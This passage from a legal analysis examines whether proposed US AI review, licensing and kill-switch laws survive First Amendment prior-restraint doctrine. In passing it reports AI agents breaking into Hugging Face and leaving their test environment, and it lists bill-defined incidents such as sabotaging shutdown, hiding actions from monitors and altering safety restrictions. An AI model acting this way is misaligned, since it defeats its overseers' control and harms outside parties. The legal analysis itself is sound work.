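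Making the agency seek a court order meets the most important requirement of *Freedman*, because an independent judge decides and the government bears the burden of persuasion. A judge's order can still be an unconstitutional prior restraint, as it was in *Near v. Minnesota*, so the agency would also need a reason strong enough to justify the order.

### A voluntary review

As of late 2026, federal policy does not formally require developers to get the government's consent before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The developer can then give the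 government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners", a limited early release that may come before the public one.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what agencies can claim section 3 allows, but it does not bar them from using other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department cited export regulations when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Another section provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an agency for ignoring section 3(c).

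Most readers accepted the order's description of its oversight as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as expanding voluntary oversight while "stopping short of formal licensing", and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, found it friendlier to industry than leaked drafts had suggested. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" and that sharing dangerous models before release should not be optional.

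The opposite worry is that developers will feel unable to refuse. Mills (2026) concluded in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Fable 5 episode shows the government is prepared to regulate model deployment directly and to reverse course once it has negotiated safeguards. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect industry's compliance. A company that saw a competitor lose its best product for 19 days may regard an invitation from the same government as nearly mandatory.

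The Supreme Court considered an invitation of that kind in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor listing titles it considered objectionable for young readers, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the listed books. The commission could not punish anyone, but the Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship without any of the safeguards a formal one would need.

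On the public facts, a developer could not yet prove that the federal framework works this way. The order attaches no penalty to refusal. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence of a hidden licence, because Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards with the government before launch and received the suspension order anyway. A developer would need evidence like the distributor's letters, such as a message from an official linking its refusal to take part with an export restriction or a lost contract. With that evidence, the framework would be hard to defend, because its benchmark is secret and nobody has to justify a decision before a judge. Under *Lakewood* and *Thomas*, a developer must be able to learn the standard an official applied.

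### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to make review compulsory. Their prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of business leaders has also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the timing uncertain. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, so sponsors will have a chance to redraft.

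An early example is S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system for interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the duties it places on developers, which support an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill is milder than a licence because it requires the developer to cooperate but does not mention a favourable result. However, it sets no deadline for the department to finish evaluating a model. If officials could keep asking for more information, the developer would be left waiting, as the Dallas businesses were for an inspector.

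Gottheimer's American AI Security Act deals with delay much better. He announced it in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models, and developers would have to give the NSA access before a first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

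The bill creates a licensing scheme, since a developer must normally satisfy an agency before releasing a model, although Gottheimer said that it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Its best feature is the automatic release when the deadline passes, which prevents the open-ended waiting for which the Dallas ordinance was struck down. If *Thomas* applies, a 60-day limit seems defensible even though it is about twice Chicago's 28 days, because testing a model takes far longer than checking whether a park is available.

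If *Freedman* applies, the full 60 days look too long, since the Court rejected 50 to 57 days in *Teitel*. A developer would also point out that four substantial modifications in a year could put a model under review for 120 to 240 days, unless the reviews overlapped with the developer's own testing. Chatbots are normally updated often, so the definition of a substantial modification could matter more than the length of a single review.

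The recommendations are the bill's weakest point. A developer that disagreed with one would have to carry it out or, presumably, sue, whereas *Freedman* places the burden of going to court on the censor. Without limits on what the NSA may recommend, its power would resemble the Lakewood mayor's power to add whatever conditions he thought necessary. The Commerce Department could set those limits by regulation, since *Lakewood* accepts a binding administrative interpretation. The regulations would have to tie every recommendation to a listed danger and to published criteria, and let a developer ask a judge for a quick ruling. The NSA would probably want to keep some of its tests secret, but a judge can examine secret evidence in private, provided that the standard is public.

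In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, led by Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

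How defensible that draft is depends on details the negotiators had not settled. If a developer could release its model unless the government objected within a fixed time, the scheme would be fairly easy to defend. If every model had to wait for clearance, the scheme would share the defects of the House bill and might lack that bill's deadline. Either way, a right to sue after the government blocks a model would leave the speaker with the burden of going to court. The draft would also need to define "unsafe", because an official free to decide what the word meant could apply it to a model's opinions.

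Other members of Congress have proposed a moratorium instead of a review. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency, according to Crowell & Moring. In the meantime, a developer could not get permission by showing that its model was safe, because nobody could grant it. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint, so they prefer approval under clear standards.

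Anthropic's draft bill leaves the decision to a judge. On Baker Botts' account, the government could stop a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and near-term and the harm would exceed SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

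These terms were written by a company that would be subject to the law, and they are favorable to it. They also come closest of the federal proposals to meeting *Freedman*, because the government must go to court and persuade a judge under a partly numerical standard. A developer could still argue that "foreseeable" and "near-term" require much less certainty than Justice Stewart did in the Pentagon Papers case. That argument would be strongest against an order that blocked a chatbot's release because of what it might explain.

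A judge's order would come too late if a developer published a model's weights before the department had heard of the danger, because the order could not retrieve them. *Freedman* leaves room for a solution, since it allows a short hold that preserves the status quo while a judge considers the case. A statute could require a developer to notify the department a few weeks before publishing the weights of a covered model. If the department did not file a case by the end of that period, the release could go ahead. If it did, the hold would continue only until a deadline for the judge's ruling.

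## Shutdown capability and orders to shut a model down

A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but a judge cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers have tried to use the developer's control in three ways, all called a "kill switch" in public debate. A law can require a developer to be able to stop its model, set the conditions under which the developer must do so, or let an official or a judge order a stop. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the shutdown capability and the government's power to order its use as one package, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) criticises them together. The two burden expression very differently, and a court could uphold a duty to build the capability while striking down an official's power to order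 a shutdown.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047's "full shutdown" applied to training and to every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the duty did not extend to published weights on other people's computers. The bill left each developer to work out how to build the shutdown capability.

A duty to build in a shutdown capability hardly restricts speech, because the model answers every question it otherwise would until somebody shuts it down. The capability does make a shutdown easier to carry out, but the state's interest is in controlling a machine that may be doing harm. That interest is unrelated to expression, since the state would want the same control over a machine that only designed proteins. The cost is probably small for a company that hosts its own model, since Anthropic took two models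 offline in June 2026 on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter. A court that applied O'Brien would very likely uphold the duty.

A stronger challenge would question how much a shutdown capability helps. SB 1047's definition of a shutdown covered only models under the developer's control, so it left out a model that had copied itself to a stranger's server, the kind of escape that worries many supporters of such laws. But an agent that attacks other companies over the internet usually depends on its developer's servers for every step, so cutting it off there ends the attack. That benefit is enough for intermediate scrutiny, which lets a legislature address part of a problem.

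Under SB 1047, the developer's own protocol set the conditions for a shutdown. Only a court could order one, through an injunction that the summary describes as an order "to modify or cease its behavior".

### What SB 53 left out

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 make developers disclose whether they could still shut down models under their control in a critical incident. The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have answered no without breaking the law. The duty would have compelled speech, but of the kind easiest to defend, because the answer is a plain fact about the company's own systems.

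The enacted law, SB 53, omits even that. It requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the developer decides whether to mention a shutdown. A developer whose framework doesn't promise one has no shutdown duty under the law.

### The orders proposed in Congress

Two House bills would go much further. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, if the system's computing power cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. The FRONTIER Act contains no general duty to build a shutdown switch, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce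 suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time |
| Conditions for lifting the order | None required | The order must state them |
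| Review within the department | The company has 48 hours to object; the Secretary has five days to answer, and silence means refusal | The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing; the Secretary has 30 days to decide and must justify the order |
| Review in court | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company petitions within 60 days | Federal trial court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
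| Largest penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The penalty in the last column comes from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which adds that wilful violations would be crimes.

The Kill Switch Act's grounds for an order mostly concern what a system does. Covered incidents include sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. None of the listed incidents consists only of advising a person about weapons, so the bill avoids much of the difficulty that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk creates under O'Brien's third condition. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons, as SB 53's does.

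Other parts of the Kill Switch Act are looser. Its definition of an incident also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions, but sets no minimum harm. A Secretary who disliked a chatbot's politics could try to describe its slant as an unintended goal. An order may also require a company to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the company's terms of service. Those terms often forbid lawful speech, so an official could use them to cut off a critic. Congress could easily fix both problems by tying loss of control to the casualty and damage figures already in the bill and dropping the reference to terms of service.

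The bill may also not cover the event that prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to others. The government could answer the first point because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The second is harder to answer because the model was unreleased. If the bill does not cover this incident, a challenger has a good argument that it does not directly address the harm.

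Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### A standing power to silence

Opponents can object to such powers as prior restraints even though neither bill requires a developer to get permission to release a model. They could argue that an official who can shut down a company's main product has power over the company even before he issues an order. The company would avoid offending him, and no court would see the criticism it decided not to publish, which is what worried the Supreme Court about the mayor in Lakewood. They could also argue that one order would end millions of conversations at once, most of them harmless.

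The developer would have to obey a shutdown order first and challenge it in court later. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Court upheld the jailing of Martin Luther King and other ministers who had marched in defiance of a court order, because they had not first asked a court to lift it. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, if the government sues a company for defying a final order, the company cannot argue in that suit that the order was invalid.

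The government's main authority in reply is *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota. A jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene and convicted him of racketeering and obscenity offences. The court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000, and ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. He argued that the forfeiture was a prior restraint because the government had taken a great deal of lawful stock along with the seven obscene items.

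In Alexander v. United States, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the term "prior restraint" describes orders that forbid particular communications before they take place. The forfeiture took Alexander's assets because of his past crimes and left him free to open another shop the next day with money unconnected to those crimes. Rehnquist also rejected the objection that the penalty would frighten other booksellers, because prison terms and large fines do that too. Four justices thought the forfeiture violated the First Amendment, but one of them, David Souter, agreed that it was not a prior restraint.

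Under *Alexander*, a duty to build a shutdown switch is not a prior restraint, because it forbids no communication. The same is true of a fine on a developer that failed to follow its own shutdown plan. *Alexander* gives much less support to an order to stop a model. Rehnquist called restraining orders and permanent injunctions against speech "classic examples of prior restraints", and an order that stops a chatbot prevents answers it has not yet given. If those answers count as anyone's protected speech, the order looks more like such an injunction than like the forfeiture the Court upheld.

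The government could argue that the developer, like Alexander, may continue with its other products. That is true under the Kill Switch Act, but the comparison is weaker under the FRONTIER Act. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order under section 8 also applies to any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the stopped model's outputs or weights. Developers commonly build new models from old ones, so an order could also cover a developer's next product.

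The government can also argue that a court order stopping a model because of a cyberattack is aimed at conduct. A court may accept this under *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court applied no First Amendment scrutiny to the closure of a bookshop used for prostitution. A more cautious court would look to the Supreme Court's rules on injunctions.

### The test for injunctions

Those rules come from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994). A Florida judge had ordered protesters not to block or interfere with access to an abortion clinic. Six months later he found they were still impeding access and issued a broader order. It kept them 36 feet from the clinic's property, limited noise during surgery hours, banned images that patients could see from inside, and barred protesters from approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic unless the patients wished to talk. It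 also prohibited demonstrations within 300 feet of staff members' homes.

Rehnquist, again writing for the Court, explained in a footnote that the order was not a prior restraint because the protesters could still express their message elsewhere and the judge had acted in response to their earlier unlawful conduct, not what they said. The judge's reliance on that conduct also made the order content-neutral. But Rehnquist applied a stricter test than the one in *Ward*, because a statute reflects a legislature's choice about the public as a whole, whereas an injunction falls on particular people and carries a greater risk of censorship and unequal treatment. An injunction must "burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest".

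*Ward* allows a rule to burden somewhat more speech than necessary, so long as the excess is not substantial, but under *Madsen* an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary. In *Madsen*, the Court upheld the limits on noise and the 36-foot zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway. It struck down the ban on images, because the clinic could close its curtains, and the 300-foot rules, because narrower limits would have been enough. Three justices would have struck down more, and thought injunctions against speech should face strict scrutiny.

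Neither House bill involves a judge's injunction, but Rehnquist's reasons apply at least as strongly to an order from a cabinet secretary. Such an order names one company, and the secretary answers to a president who may have quarrelled with that company. A court would probably require the order to satisfy *Madsen*, as long as it did not depend on the content of the model's answers. If it did depend on that content, the government would face strict scrutiny and the full presumption against prior restraints.

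### Three days, and no end date

Suppose that agents running on a hosted model are breaking into hospital networks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security orders the company to stop the whole model for three days. The government's interest is plainly significant. Under *Madsen*, the dispute would be whether a smaller measure would have worked. If the company can identify the accounts behind the attack, or switch off the model's ability to use other software, a full stop unnecessarily takes the model away from translators and students. If nobody yet knows which accounts are responsible, the full stop may be the only measure that works. The Kill Switch Act steers officials toward smaller measures by requiring action "proportionate" to the incident. In writing its rules, the department must also consider slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

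Procedure matters even when an order lasts only three days. In *Carroll v. President and Commissioners of Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court held invalid a 10-day order against a white supremacist party's rally because officials in a Maryland town had obtained it without trying to notify the party. An official who can reach a company's lawyers by telephone has little excuse for not hearing them first. The FRONTIER Act requires the official to hear the company first unless the risk is so imminent that there is no time, which the official must then explain in writing. The Kill Switch Act does not require a hearing first.

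A three-day order against an attack in progress should survive if the government gives notice and tries to limit the order's scope. An order with no end date is much harder to defend, because its justification weakens as investigators learn more. The government may be justified in stopping everything in the first hours, when it knows little. After a month it should know which capability caused the harm, and *Madsen* would require it to lift the order for the rest of the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order would continue until the Secretary lifted it or a court set it aside, and the court would have no deadline to rule.

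The FRONTIER Act's final orders are better designed. Each must say what would end it, the Secretary must lift it once the risk has passed, and a renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The provisional order is weaker. A federal court's restraining order issued without notice to the other side can ordinarily last no more than 14 days, or 28 with an extension. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order could follow for 90, so a model could be offline for 135 days on one finding. During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional claims, which the bill describes as claims against the section itself or the Secretary's authority. A developer that accepted the section but thought a particular order violated the First Amendment might have to wait to challenge it. Judges would probably read the clause broadly to avoid that result, but the drafters could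 prevent the problem by letting courts hear any First Amendment claim immediately.

A clause in the FRONTIER Act would protect developers by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who relied on that ground could no longer use export regulations as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June.

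### The suit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California judge for an order broader than anything the House bills allow. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, the Associated Press reported. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. The unlawful practice they allege is a public nuisance, meaning a serious interference with public health or with people's use of property, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

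The case had barely begun by the end of November. In California, a defendant has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that the suit concerns future models and does not affect people who use existing ones.

Although the plaintiffs are private, a judge's order is an act of the state, so the First Amendment limits it. The companies will probably cite *Near*, in which Minnesota also used nuisance law, and *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* (1980). In *Vance* the Supreme Court struck down a Texas nuisance law that let a judge bar a cinema from showing unnamed films in the future because it had shown obscene ones in the past. A freeze would likewise forbid models that do not exist yet because of what earlier ones did. The plaintiffs can answer that their complaint is about break-ins and loss of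 control, which have nothing to do with any message a model's output conveys. They have the stronger argument on training, which communicates with nobody, but the ban on deployment is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

*Madsen* would still be a serious obstacle. The Court said that a judge may consider the failure of an earlier, narrower order when issuing a broader one. No court has yet ordered these five companies to take narrower steps, such as isolating their test systems or monitoring their agents. An injunction also has to rest on each defendant's own conduct, and the companies' records differ, so proof that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would not justify an order against Google. OpenAI had also voluntarily paused training its most capable models, which makes an order against it look less necessary, at least while the pause lasts.

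The plaintiffs also need a workable condition for ending the freeze. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, as saying that the freeze should last until the technology is "under control and the American people have a say". A judge could not tell when a company had met that condition. It would be much easier to defend an order that lasted until an outside evaluator confirmed that a company's agents could not leave its test systems.

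States have asked for similar orders in two other sets of cases. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was pending when the nonprofits sued. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, asking for, among other things, an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request is more precise, but if "oversight" means that an overseer must consent, it raises the same problems as a licence. The eight states' wording would require a judge to decide which values a model should have, and OpenAI could object that the state was choosing opinions.

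The nonprofits' complaint relies heavily on warnings by the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Courts may use a defendant's words as evidence. But if such a suit succeeded, lawyers would advise executives to say less about danger, and the public would lose some of its best information.

### How far a shutdown duty deters open weights

SB 1047's shutdown clause gave developers little reason to keep their weights private, because it applied only to models they still controlled. The pressure to keep weights private came from the bill's bar on release and its duty to install safeguards, which both covered derivatives, including versions modified by third parties.

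The Kill Switch Act is less clear. A company that only publishes weights probably falls outside it, because the bill applies to those who offer a system through an interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". A company that sells hosted access to a model and also publishes its weights could be covered, and would then have to be able to "terminate user access to such technology" and "shut down such technology". Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not limit these duties to copies the company controls. On a literal reading, the company could not both publish its weights and comply, so every large developer with a commercial service would keep its weights private. The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use would rarely help, since many open licences permit commercial use.

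The department could settle this by rule, because the bill directs it to consider how a company makes its weights available when it updates the definitions each year. It could exempt open models or cover more of them. Congress could also remove the doubt by copying SB 1047's limit. That would barely reduce safety, because an order to a developer can't stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

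The FRONTIER Act would deter open release less directly. It treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which triggers a new public report on the model's risks. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so a researcher who had already downloaded the model and worked alone could apparently continue using it.

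A working shutdown switch also weakens the case for reviewing a hosted model before release, because the government can wait for evidence of danger and then act. A developer could cite the switch as the milder alternative that *McCullen* requires the government to consider. Developers of open-weight models cannot make that argument, so a government that relies on shutdown orders will be tempted to check those models before publication, when the First Amendment objections are strongest.
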